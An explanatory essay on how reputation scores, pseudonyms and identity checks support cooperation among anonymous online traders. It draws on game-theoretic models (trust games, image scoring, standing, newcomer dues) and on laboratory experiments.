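# Reputation scores in place of verified identity: cooperation among anonymous online partners

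## What does a person need to know about an anonymous partner?

A reputation score is a public summary of reports on an account's past conduct, such as the tally of positive and negative ratings that eBay shows for each trader. People use these scores to decide whether to deal with strangers online, usually without learning the strangers' legal names. The main alternative is an identity check, in which a third party ties an account to a particular legal person, usually using documents or biometrics such as a face scan. Both can make it safer to deal with a stranger, but they do so in different ways, and one cannot always replace the other.

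*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) describes how used books are sold on Amazon. The seller, who may be a bookshop or a private individual, posts a price and a description of the book's condition. The buyer pays through Amazon, and the seller then sends the book directly to the buyer. Because the buyer pays before seeing the book, the seller can send a worse copy than the description promised, or send nothing and keep the money. Buyers in traditional markets can usually inspect the goods first, or "squeeze the orange", as Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) put it, and they can also judge the seller by their premises and standing in the community. Online, the buyer also cannot count on the promise of repeat custom to keep the seller honest. In five months of eBay data that Bolton and colleagues cite, 89 percent of encounters were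 one-time.

Economists distinguish two problems with anonymous partners, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the temptation to cheat after the other party has committed. The same seller might behave well or badly depending on the consequences, so the remedy is to attach consequences to cheating. Adverse selection occurs when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones and will pay only a price that allows for the bad ones. Careful sellers find that price too low and leave, which lowers the average quality of those who remain. The remedy is information about which sellers are good. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) separated the two effects in an anonymous product market where a change to the feedback system made it easier for buyers to report a bad experience. Buyer satisfaction rose significantly, but the rate at which sellers left the market did not change. This suggests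 that existing sellers took more trouble, rather than that the worst of them left.

### The trade as a game

In Bolton and his co-authors' version of the sale, the buyer and seller each start with 35 units of money. The price is 35, the buyer values the item at 50, and supplying it costs the seller 20.

| What happens | Buyer ends with | Seller ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer does not buy | 35 | 35 |
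| The buyer pays and the seller ships | 50 | 50 |
| The buyer pays and the seller keeps the money | 0 | 70 |

This is a trust game, in which one party makes itself vulnerable by moving first and the other then chooses whether to honour or exploit that trust. An honest sale leaves the pair with 100 units between them. Cheating leaves them with 70, the same total as no sale, so it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. But a seller who cares only about money, and for whom the sale has no later consequences, will cheat to get 70 units instead of 50. A buyer who foresees this won't buy, and each party misses a gain of 15.

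In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-sided relative of the trust game, both parties choose at once and either can cheat, as when two collectors post rare cards to each other on the same day. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a version in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. A player scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does. Both players therefore need to know something about their partner, whereas in the trust game only the buyer does, because the seller already has the money.

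The buyer needs to know the probability, p, that the seller will ship. Buying brings 50p on average and staying out brings 35, so p must be at least 70 percent for buying to make sense. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, ran the game once in a classroom, with anonymous partners and real money at stake, and found that 37 percent of the 30 sellers were willing to ship. That is more than pure self-interest predicts, but a buyer facing those sellers would still have ended with only 18.5 units on average. Only 27 percent of buyers took the risk. Multiplying the two rates, Bolton and Ockenfels (2008), in *The Limits of Trust in Economic Transactions*, conclude that about one encounter in ten would end in a completed trade.

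Many buyers need more than a 70 percent chance that the seller will ship, because people dislike being cheated as well as losing money. Bolton and colleagues model this by subtracting a penalty from each trader's income, equal to r times the square of the gap between the two incomes, where r measures how much the trader minds unequal results. A seller ships if 50 is greater than 70 − 4,900r, that is, if r is above roughly 0.004. To a buyer with that same borderline r, being cheated feels like a loss of 20 on top of ending with nothing, so the condition for buying becomes 50p − 20(1 − p) ≥ 35, and the required probability rises to 79 percent. Consistent with this, experiments by Bohnet and Zeckhauser, which Bolton and colleagues discuss, found that people accept worse odds from a lottery than from a person who might betray them.

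### From anonymous partner to verified identity

How much a buyer can learn about that probability depends on what name, if any, the seller uses. A partner is strictly anonymous if nobody can link any of their actions to an earlier or later one. The classroom sellers were anonymous in this sense, as is anyone who takes a new name for each deal. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, call such a name a transaction pseudonym and note that, if the holder uses it exactly once, it gives the same anonymity as having no name.

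From here on, "pseudonym" means a lasting account name or key that links a party's actions without revealing who the party is. It has to be hard for others to use, because a stranger acting under the name could ruin or exploit the record its holder has built. A cryptographic key pair provides this protection. The public key serves as the name, and only the holder of the matching private key can sign messages under it.

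A person may hold many pseudonyms, but a pseudonym is unique if each person can hold only one in a given community. Pfitzmann and Hansen record the term "is-a-person pseudonym" for a name from an agency that guarantees at most one per individual. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, one for each social arena, that have no connection to the holder's true name. More recently, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that an issuer gives at most once to each eligible person, and that lets the holder use a different, unlinkable pseudonym at every service.

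At the far end stands verified identity: an account that a third party has tied to a particular legal person.

A seller can be at different points on this scale for different observers. A shopkeeper sees a bank account number only as a pseudonym, for example, but the bank can match it to a verified identity. Daniel Solove, who wrote *The Future of Reputation*, distinguishes on TeachPrivacy between anonymity, where the public cannot connect words with a real name, and traceability, where somebody can make the connection if there is a compelling reason. Many online sellers are anonymous in this sense but still traceable.

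Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability online usually fails because identities are disposable, and seldom because of anonymity itself. Offline, many people have a reputation but no public name. The sociologist Gary Marx gives the example of graffiti writers, who become well known by their signed nicknames while most people don't know who they are. In *What's in a Name?*, Marx (1999) treats the legal name as only one of seven kinds of identity knowledge. Others include a person's location, recognisable habits and membership of a social category.

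### What an identity check supplies

"Verify the seller" therefore bundles together several services that a buyer might want, and a platform can often provide them separately.

Among other things, a person needs to be able to link an anonymous partner's present conduct to their past conduct. If a seller cheated last month, the buyer would like to know that this is the same seller. A legal name can provide that link if somebody keeps a record under it, but a pseudonym works equally well. Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that people can establish a reputation by continuing to use one pseudonym.

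A person also needs to know that the platform limits each partner to one account. Without that limit, someone can drop an account with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. They can also run many accounts at once to gain influence, for example by rating themselves, which is called a Sybil attack. Checking documents enforces the limit only if the platform also refuses a second account on the same documents. A platform can also enforce the limit without public names by giving each person one unique pseudonym.

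Knowing who a partner is can also provide recourse, the power to punish them or recover losses outside the platform, for example through a court. Marx lists this among the standard reasons for asking who somebody is, because it makes it possible to secure a loan with collateral, extract payment and give people what they deserve. For a purchase as small as a used book, this power is mostly unusable in practice. Bolton and colleagues leave courts out of their game because they consider legal enforcement typically too expensive to be a credible threat, and Bakos and Dellarocas (2002) treat online reputation as an alternative to the legal system for the same reason.

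Where recourse works, it deters cheating even on a seller's last sale, which a record of conduct cannot do. It need not involve a public name. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe identity brokers, who know the holder of a pseudonym and will disclose the name under conditions fixed in advance. They also suggest attaching funds to a pseudonym to cover claims. Suppose the seller in the game sets aside 35 units that go to the buyer if the item never arrives. Cheating now leaves the seller with 35 units, while shipping leaves 50. This works without anyone knowing who the seller is, provided someone can establish whether the item arrived.

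Finally, a check can show whether a party is an adult or a child, a licensed electrician or an amateur, a person or a program. Marx's examples of eligibility include voting, driving and surgery. But a buyer cannot tell from a stranger's legal name whether the stranger is honest. Knowing that a seller's documents are in order tells the buyer little about the 70 percent, unless the buyer can use the name to find a record or go to court.

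| Partner | Link to past conduct | One account per person | Recourse | Kind of party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous partner | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Pseudonym with a score | Yes | No | No | Past conduct only |
| Unique pseudonym with a score | Yes | Yes | No | Past conduct, and that the holder is one person |
| Verified identity | If somebody keeps a record under the name | If the platform refuses second accounts | If enforcement is worth its cost | Whatever the documents show |

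A reputation score requires the link, because reports about unconnected acts do not form a record. The score gives a buyer part of the information about the kind of party, namely how that party has treated others, which the buyer can use to estimate p. It does not prevent anyone from opening a second account or help a buyer recover money. Any influence it has on a seller must therefore come from sales the seller still hopes to make.

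### When honesty pays

We can calculate that force by repeating the buyer-seller game, with d as the chance after each round that there will be another. Buyers can see the seller's record, and they buy only if the seller has never failed to ship.

An honest seller earns 50 in every round. A cheat earns 70 once and then 35 in every later round, as nobody buys. Cheating therefore gains 20 now and costs 15 in each round still to come. The expected number of later rounds is d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Honesty pays if

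15d/(1 − d) ≥ 20,

which simplifies to d ≥ 4/7, or about 57 percent. Put differently, the seller must expect at least one and a third further sales on average. At d = 1/2 the expected future loss is only 15, and the seller cheats. At d = 9/10 the loss is 135 and the temptation of 20 looks trivial.

Later buyers can punish a seller for cheating someone else, and it makes no difference to the seller's calculation which buyer does the punishing. A score can therefore take the place of a long acquaintance. Helping people who have a record of helping others is called indirect reciprocity, which Bolton and colleagues describe as "I trust you because you were trustworthy with others before."

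The same reasoning covers other stakes. If a cheater gains g once and loses c in every later round, honesty is the better choice when d is at least g/(g + c). In Friedman and Resnick's prisoner's dilemma, g and c both equal 1 when a single act of cheating ends all cooperation, so the threshold is one half, which matches their condition that no more than half of the players leave after each round. A seller who receives one order ten times the usual size, with only ordinary sales to follow, gains 200 by cheating and stays honest only if d is at least 93 percent, so a good score earned on small sales is poor evidence that the seller will fill that order honestly.

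If buyers forgive a cheat after shunning them for one round, the expected loss is 15d, which is always less than 20, so cheating is profitable however long the seller expects to stay. With two rounds of shunning, honesty is worthwhile only if d is at least about 76 percent. Buyers who want to forgive must either accept more cheating or deal only with sellers who expect to stay longer.

All of this assumes that the record is true, though people can fake ratings, and that nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. If the seller knew, cheating in that round could not hurt later sales, so buyers would not buy in it, and the round before would become the last one that mattered. Among purely selfish traders, the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round, and no trade takes place.

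The calculation also assumes that the cheat cannot come back under another name. A cheat loses the 15 units per round only by having to keep the spoiled account. Friedman and Resnick make this assumption explicit in their model, where players with fixed identifiers, such as real-world names, can sustain full cooperation by punishing only those who have cheated. That strategy fails once players can change identifiers freely, because a cheat can return and be treated like any other newcomer. Sellers could not change their online identity in the laboratory markets that Bolton and colleagues ran to test a feedback system, but Friedman and Resnick pointed out that doing so on the Internet may take only a few keystrokes.

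## How can a score make strangers cooperate?

Suppose for now that each person keeps one account permanently. A score can then deter cheating if later partners act on it. In the book sale they have good reason to, because avoiding a known cheat saves them money. In other dealings, people must give something up to punish a cheat, and it is less obvious why they would do so over a wrong done to somebody else. Economists have looked for rules that everyone would find worth following, while biologists have asked which habits would spread through a population.

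### Labels that follow a player from partner to partner

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found that players who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even when each knows only their own experience. This can work by contagion, where anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everybody, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. But honest traders suffer along with the cheat, and one parcel lost in the post could start the same spread of cheating.

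Kandori's other main result is more useful for online trade. If each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically, sufficiently patient players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995) proves a similar theorem with a less demanding definition of a stable outcome.

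In *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, Dal Bó (2005) describes how such a system works. When two players meet, each sees the other's label. Their actions and current labels determine the labels they carry to their next partners. Neither needs to know who the other's past partners were. Dal Bó gives the example of a surfing camp where a camper who cuts in on too many waves has to wear a bright pink jersey with a hog on it the next day. Everyone else may then cut in on that camper, including people who saw none of the offences.

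Two labels are enough. Call players "nice" or "guilty", as Dal Bó does, and let them play Friedman and Resnick's prisoner's dilemma (1 each for cooperating, 0 each for cheating, 2 for a lone cheat and −1 for the victim). One workable set of rules is:

- Two nice players cooperate.
- When a nice player meets a guilty one, the guilty player cooperates and the nice player cheats.
- A guilty player who accepts this treatment becomes nice again.
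- Anyone who breaks a rule is guilty in the next round.

Suppose everybody else is nice. A nice player who cheats gets 2 now instead of 1, but loses 1 in the next round instead of gaining 1. A guilty player who refuses the penalty and cheats back gets 0 now instead of −1, but also loses 1 in the next round instead of gaining 1. Each gains 1 now and loses 2 later. If d is the chance of another round, both follow the rules when 2d ≥ 1, so d must be at least one half. A nice player also has no reason to be lenient, because cooperating with a guilty partner yields 1 instead of 2 and brings a guilty label.

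One round of punishment is enough to deter a player here, although one round of shunning did not deter the bookseller, because a guilty player has to take a loss and the bookseller only missed a profit.

Labels can support unfair arrangements just as well. In one of Dal Bó's examples, four people play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. One, the "king", always cheats, and the three "serfs" always cooperate. The king gets 4 in every round, while each serf gets an average of 1/3. A patient serf still goes along, because any disobedience would end cooperation among the serfs too. So traders may obey a rating system, but that is no evidence that it treats them fairly.

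### Image scoring

Somebody has to design the rules of a label system. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) asked whether a simpler habit could spread without a designer because players who follow it do better and leave more offspring.

In their game, two randomly chosen players meet, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or do nothing. Everyone starts with an image score of 0. A donor's score rises by one after helping and falls by one after refusing, while the recipient's score stays the same. Each player has a threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. A player with k = 0, for example, helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

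Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players. Each act of help gave the recipient b = 1 and took c = 0.1 from the donor. The average player took part in only 2.5 encounters per generation, so almost nobody met the same partner twice. Players started with a random mix of thresholds (k), the minimum score a recipient needed to get their help. After 166 generations, every player had k = 0 and so helped anyone whose score was at least 0.

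How often must donors know the recipient's record for this to work? Call that probability q. Nowak and Sigmund answer with a simplified model in which the score shows only a player's last choice as a donor, and donors help anyone whose record they don't know. Take a population of such helpers, in which each player is a donor half the time and a recipient half the time. For each pair of turns, a helper pays c and receives b. A player who never helps pays nothing, and receives b only from donors who don't know the record, which comes to b(1 − q) on average. Helping is the better policy if

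b − c > b(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > c/b.

Suppose giving costs the donor 2 francs and brings the recipient 4, so c/b is one half. A helper nets 2 francs per pair of turns, one as donor and one as recipient. If donors know the recipient's record 40 percent of the time, a player who never helps gets 2.4 francs and does better than the helper. If they know it 75 percent of the time, that player gets only 1 franc.

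Players must also stay long enough for their records to matter, because a player who has not yet refused anyone still looks good. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the francs example, that threshold is 5 rounds when q is 75 percent and 11 when q is 60 percent. The population must also start with enough players who check records. If there are too few, players who never help take over, which suggests that a new platform cannot count on a score to work until a fair number of its users look at it.

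In another set of simulations, only about ten bystanders saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100. The percentage fell because a smaller share of the players in a larger group saw any given act. A public score removes this disadvantage of larger groups, since a stranger's record is equally easy to look up in a market of any size.

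Cooperation can break down even when nearly everyone helps. In such a population, players who check scores do no better than players who help everybody, so the share of unconditional helpers can grow by chance. Once there are many of them, players who never help can exploit them and spread. Later, players who check scores drive out those who never help, and the cycle repeats.

### Refusing for a good reason

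An image score does not show why somebody refused to help. If Ann refuses to help Bob because Bob never helps anyone, her score falls just as it would if she had refused an honest person, and other players may then refuse her. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which players damage their own reputations if they refuse low scorers but erode cooperation if they help them.

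The same flaw makes mistakes spread. In one case of Nowak and Sigmund's simplified model, everyone helps good players and refuses bad ones, every record is visible, and 1 percent of intended help fails by accident. Players with a bad label can clear it by helping a good recipient, but good players who refuse a bad recipient get a bad label themselves. These two effects cancel exactly in the model's equations, so every accident adds to the number of bad labels. The share of good players falls by half a percent of its current value each round, which leaves about 61 percent after 100 rounds and eventually almost none. A running total is more forgiving than a label that shows only the last act, but it still penalizes Ann.

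The economist Robert Sugden's standing rule removes it. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing somebody who is in good standing. Ann can then refuse Bob without losing her own good standing. In the example, only accidents now create new bad labels, and the same arithmetic gives a stable population with 1 percent of players in bad standing at any time.

Other rules also treat Ann better than image scoring does, but they differ on how to judge someone who helps Bob. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) propose in *Stern-Judging* that helping a bad player should earn a bad reputation and refusing to help should earn a good one. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) propose in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* that the donor's image should stay unchanged, a rule they call "Staying".

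| Rule | Donor helps a good player | Donor refuses a good player | Donor helps a bad player | Donor refuses a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Score rises | Score falls | Score rises | Score falls |
| Standing | Good | Bad | No loss | No loss |
| Stern-judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa compared rules of this kind systematically and identified a "leading eight" that sustain cooperation best. In all eight, a donor who helps a good player is good, a donor who refuses a good player is bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad player stays good. The rules differ in how they judge three other cases: a good donor who helps a bad player, a bad donor who helps a bad player, and a bad donor who refuses a bad player. The donor in each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. Standing,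 stern-judging and Staying are among them, but image scoring is not. Sasaki and colleagues say there is still no consensus on which norm is best.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone knows and agrees on who is good. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, argues that this makes standing hard to use in practice. To judge whether Ann's refusal was fair, an observer has to know Bob's standing at the time, which may depend on whether Bob's own last refusal was fair, and so on through earlier encounters. If the observer has missed one of these encounters, they may be unable to judge Ann's refusal. Missing information is less of a problem for an image score, because somebody with a score of +15 will still have a positive score if the observer has missed a few acts.

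Another problem with private opinions is that one disagreement can lead to others. Suppose Dana refuses to help Carl. Ann thinks Carl is bad, so she approves of the refusal. Ben thinks Carl is good, perhaps because he misheard a story, so he now thinks Dana is bad. When Ben later refuses to help Dana, Ann sees an unjustified refusal and thinks worse of him. A platform that publishes a single label for Carl prevents this, even if the label is wrong, because Ann and Ben then judge Dana by the same information.

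Online buyers mostly avoid the problem of justified refusal, because they don't usually get a rating for passing over a seller with a bad record and can buy from somebody else. In Roberts's model of partner choice, image scoring produced the familiar cycles of cooperation and defection when players were paired at random, but almost complete cooperation when they could choose whom to help.

### What people did in the laboratory

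In 2000, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested whether people reward those who have helped others. In the experiment, which Milinski's review summarises, eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. Donors could give up 2 francs so that the recipient received 4, and they knew that the recipient would never be able to repay them. Before deciding, they saw all of the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

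This would be true under either image scoring or standing. To tell the two apart, Milinski and his colleagues put six ordinary subjects in each of 23 groups with a planted player who always refused to help. Over 16 rounds, people who refused to help this player were refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also made up for their refusals by giving more to others, which would be pointless if they expected everyone to see the refusals as fair. So people seem to use image scoring, the simpler rule, even when they have seen every previous encounter and could use standing, the better one.

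Another experiment in Milinski's review, by Semmann and colleagues, tested whether people contribute more to a group when their reputation carries over to another game. Groups of six played a public goods game, in which each player can pay into a common pool that the experimenters increase and share out equally, so players who pay nothing do best. Each subject had two pseudonyms. They used one only in the public goods game and the other also in a helping game, where a good reputation earned them money. Subjects contributed much more under the name they used in both games. Neither name revealed who they were, but a bad reputation under the shared name could reduce their earnings in the helping game.

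The subjects had to keep the record attached to that name, whereas some subjects in Toshio Yamagishi and Masafumi Matsuda's market experiments could discard a bad one.

Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, cites trade experiments by Claudia Keser (2003) and by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels as evidence that one positive or negative mark, from the last transaction only, can sustain high cooperation among strangers. But in an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck, whose players also saw only one previous round, cooperation rarely exceeded 50 percent.

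In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels also ran the book sale as a laboratory market in three versions. In the first, buyers kept meeting new sellers and knew nothing about them. In the second, buyers again met new sellers but could see each seller's record. In the third, the same buyer and seller stayed together throughout. Feedback substantially increased trade among strangers, but fixed partners traded even more.

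Bolton and his co-authors explain the gap as a public goods problem. Suppose 65 percent of sellers always ship and the rest never do. Trying an unknown seller then brings a buyer 32.5 units on average, compared with 35 for staying out, so a buyer who expects only one encounter declines. A buyer who will face the same seller for ten more rounds should accept, because there is a 65 percent chance that the seller is honest and the buyer will gain 15 units in each of those rounds. The test is worth 97.5 units on average, for an expected cost of 2.5. In a market with feedback, the test yields the same information, but most of the benefit goes to other buyers. Each buyer would rather let somebody else take the risk, so some honest sellers never get the chance to build a record.

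Kuwabara found the same ranking in an online hiring game. He gave 101 students 10 points each per round to hire an agent for up to ten hours. Good service returned three times what the student had spent, and poor service returned half. Without a safeguard, the students spent 30 to 40 percent of their points. They spent more when they could see and rate each agent's feedback, still more when they kept the same agent, and nearly everything when a contract gave agents a 90 percent chance of being fined for poor service.

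The agents were computer programs that always gave good service, so worse behaviour by the agents cannot explain the gap between feedback and fixed partners. The students were more willing to rely on their own experience than on a stranger's score. They did still read the scores. When an agent with 91 percent positive feedback appeared in a market where most had 100 percent, spending fell sharply for that round and then recovered.

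### Do scores weaken trust or social ties?

Kuwabara mainly wanted to know what happens when the safeguard is removed. Earlier research had found that contracts and fines can backfire. People who behave well under a threat, and see others do the same, may attribute that good behavior to the threat. Once the threat is gone, they trust each other less than people who never had a contract. If scores had the same effect, a rating system could make its users less trusting elsewhere.

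After eight rounds, Kuwabara moved his students to a market with new agents and no safeguards. Students who had used contracts now hired for fewer hours than those who had never had any protection, and students who had kept one agent hired for no more hours than that unprotected group. Those who had used scores hired for about 1.6 hours more than it did, so in this setting the scores seem to have strengthened trust in strangers.

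To check whether the contract group had simply felt a bigger change in risk, Kuwabara repeated the experiment with contracts that worked only half the time, which brought spending down to the level seen with scores. The users of scores were still more trusting after the safeguards were gone. He attributes this to the risk that a score leaves in place. People who take that risk and come out well can think of themselves as trusting and of others as trustworthy, whereas under a strong contract they learn nothing about either. He did not measure these self-perceptions directly.

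The evidence that scores make people more trustworthy is weaker. When 83 students played the agent's role, those who had worked under a score gave better service after its removal than the unprotected group did in the same rounds. However, the difference was not statistically significant when Kuwabara compared the scored group with the unprotected group's first three rounds, which is arguably the fairer comparison. Bohnet and Huck, whose subjects dealt with real people, found that trust and trustworthiness returned to the baseline once the score was removed. Kuwabara suggests that a score may have to produce a lot of honest behaviour before it has any lasting benefit.

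He also surveyed eBay users and had them play a trust game with a stranger for money. Users with more positive feedback were more trusting and more trustworthy if they reported their feedback score before the game, but not if they reported it afterwards. This suggests that reminding people of a good record can influence how they act shortly afterwards, but it is not evidence that years of trading on eBay make people more trusting in general.

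A related objection is that reputation scores can weaken personal ties. People grow closer partly by taking risks for each other, and a kind act means less if it might be an attempt to earn a good rating. Parigi and State found in 2014 that members of a couch-surfing site named fewer close friends on the site after it introduced reputation features. Strahringer and Corten tested the idea in *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange?*, using a laboratory market with 168 subjects in groups of six.

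Over 20 to 30 rounds, pairs of subjects agreed on a trade, and then each decided how much to send, up to five units more or less than promised. In half of the groups, subjects saw only how others had treated them, while in the other half they saw how everyone had treated everyone else. At the end, each subject could give money to the others and rated how close they felt to them.

The public record made people more generous, and average earnings rose by 7 percent, from 47 to 50 cents per round. Each generous act also did less to bring people together, as the objection predicts. With the public record, the link between a partner's generosity and the size of the final gift was about 43 percent weaker, and the link with reported closeness was about 32 percent weaker. The increase in generous acts roughly offset this. Reported closeness averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both conditions,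 and the size of the final gifts did not differ significantly.

Subjects also did not trade with more strangers when records were public. About 57 percent of possible pairs traded at least once, compared with 61 percent when records were private. Strahringer and Corten suggest that a public record helps people find a good partner quickly, after which they see little reason to look further. They think the couch-surfing results may differ because hosts there do a favour without an explicit bargain, whereas their own subjects negotiated over money.

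## What is lost when anyone can open a new account?

So far, every player has had only one record. Whitewashing lets players replace a bad record by opening a new account, and it also casts suspicion on genuine newcomers, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick give two examples from health support forums, both reported by the *New York Times* in 1998. Members of an eating-disorder chat room threw out a woman who had invented her story, and she turned up in other groups with new stories. In a group for parents of premature babies, members found that "Kim", who had said she was 15, had deceived them for months. They then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents of premature babies. Some members stopped posting, and the suspicion deterred some innocent newcomers.

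Friedman and Resnick asked how much of this suspicion is unavoidable. In each round of their model, M players meet in random pairs and play the same prisoner's dilemma as before (1 each for cooperating, 2 for a lone cheat and −1 for the victim). After each round, a fraction a of the players leaves, regardless of how they played, and the same number of new players arrives. Every account's history is public, and new accounts are free. With a small probability e, a player who means to cooperate cheats by mistake, or the reverse, perhaps because of a failed connection or a typing error. With the same probability, a player accidentally loses an account and has to start again. Welfare is the average payoff per player per round, so it is 1 if everybody cooperates and 0 if everybody cheats.

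### Punishing the cheat, or punishing everyone

If accounts are permanent, punishing cheaters is enough to sustain cooperation. One round of punishment works, as it did with the "nice" and "guilty" labels, and newcomers count as nice. Mistakes do little damage because each one leads to only one round of punishment. If players make mistakes 1 percent of the time, welfare is still at least 0.98.

With free accounts, the cheat takes a new name before the punishment arrives, and can collect 2 in every round.

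One way around this is to punish everyone, so that if any player cheats once, all players cheat forever. A new name is then no protection, because there is no cooperation left to exploit. At 10 percent turnover, a player expects nine more rounds, so cheating would gain 1 unit and lose 9. But this works only if nobody makes a mistake. In a community of 1,000 players with a 1 percent error rate, about ten people cheat by mistake in the first round, and cooperation ends. A more forgiving version, in which everyone cheats for a few rounds and then cooperates again, also fails, because someone makes a mistake in almost every round. The punishment hardly ever stops, so players gain nothing by behaving well.

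### Newcomer dues

The remaining option is to make a new account less valuable than an old one, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two veterans (accounts with a clean history). When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran cheats in some rounds, which are chosen by a random signal that everyone can see. Anyone who breaks these rules can expect every partner to cheat them, so they are better off opening a new account and paying the dues again.

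How often must veterans collect? Suppose turnover is 10 percent, mistakes are negligible and the population is large. A veteran who cheats out of turn gains 1 and has a 90 percent chance of playing the next round, as a newcomer. If veterans collect dues in that round, there are two cases:

- Nine times out of ten the returning cheat meets a veteran, and gets −1 instead of 1.
- One time in ten the cheat meets another newcomer, and gets 1 instead of the 2 that a veteran would have taken.

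With 10 percent turnover, the average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Cheating brings no net gain if 0.9 × 1.9 × s is at least 1, where s is the share of rounds in which veterans collect, so s must be at least about 58 percent. For any turnover a, the minimum is s = 1/((1 − a)(2 − a)).

Each time a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the pair is 1 unit worse off. Veterans make up 90 percent of players, a tenth of them meet a newcomer, and they cheat that newcomer 58 percent of the time. The loss per player is therefore about 0.053, which lowers welfare from 1 to about 0.947. In general, welfare is 1 − a/(2 − a), where a is the share of players who are newcomers.

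| Share of players replaced each round | Average stay | Rounds in which veterans collect dues | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 58% | 0.947 |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 76% | 0.857 |

Each person loses about the same amount in every row, a little over half a unit in a lifetime, but a community with high turnover has more people taking this loss at any one time. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) likewise found, in a model of file-sharing networks, that penalising all newcomers hurts performance significantly only when turnover is high.

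At 10 percent turnover, a newcomer can expect to lose about 1.05 units in the first round and later recover about half of that by collecting from others, though someone who leaves early never recovers it.

Dues can take many forms outside the model. On eBay, a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. When people trade cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation sends first and takes the risk.

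### Why no other rule does much better

It seems wasteful to punish newcomers for what somebody else might have done, and one might hope for a cleverer rule. Friedman and Resnick prove that there isn't one, at least in large communities. Take a turnover below 30 percent and any level of welfare above 1 − a/(2 − a), however slightly. If mistakes are rare enough, and the population is large enough that many still happen in every round, no equilibrium reaches that level. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

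The first of the proof's two ideas is that veterans must, on average, expect enough more than newcomers to make starting again unattractive. Charging newcomers dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare them, because with 1,000 players and a 1 percent error rate, only about one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes. Adjusting the dues to the amount of cheating doesn't help much either. About ten people slip in each round anyway, so one more act of cheating barely changes the total, and would-be cheats expect about the same treatment as newcomers whether or not they cheat.

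The other idea is that having veterans cheat newcomers opens up this gap with the least total loss, because part of what newcomers lose goes to veterans and widens the gap further. If instead nobody dealt with newcomers in their first round, then at 10 percent turnover, 19 percent of players would earn nothing in any given round, either because they are new or because their partner is. Even this would not deter cheating, since the cheat gains 1 and loses only 0.81 on average. For the same reason, Friedman and Resnick conclude that letting newcomers start with small stakes is less efficient than a transfer from newcomers to veterans.

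The condition about many mistakes per round is essential. In a group of 20 people who each make a mistake once in a thousand rounds, 98 percent of rounds have no mistakes, and the group can waive dues after each of those rounds. A small forum can therefore reasonably trust newcomers until something goes wrong, much as the parents' group did before Kim.

Cooperation suffers because people can replace their accounts, not just because populations are large or members come and go. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) studies large populations with turnover in which players cannot drop their records. If updates to a record can depend on both partners' actions, an equilibrium can support any action that leaves players strictly better off than the worst outcome others could impose on them. Friedman and Resnick's remedy, a certificate limited to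 one per person, also restores full cooperation in their model because it makes accounts impossible to replace.

### Charging for accounts

The theorem also depends on whether players can pay each other money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a newcomer has to lose 2 for a veteran to gain 1, whereas money can change hands without waste. The bookseller from the first section gains 20 units by keeping the buyer's money. If there is a 90 percent chance of another sale, requiring new sellers to discount their first sale by about 22 units offsets that temptation, because 0.9 × 22.2 = 20. The new seller would charge about 13 for a book that costs 20 to supply. The buyer gains what the seller gives up, so the pair loses nothing overall, provided that honest newcomers can afford to begin at a loss.

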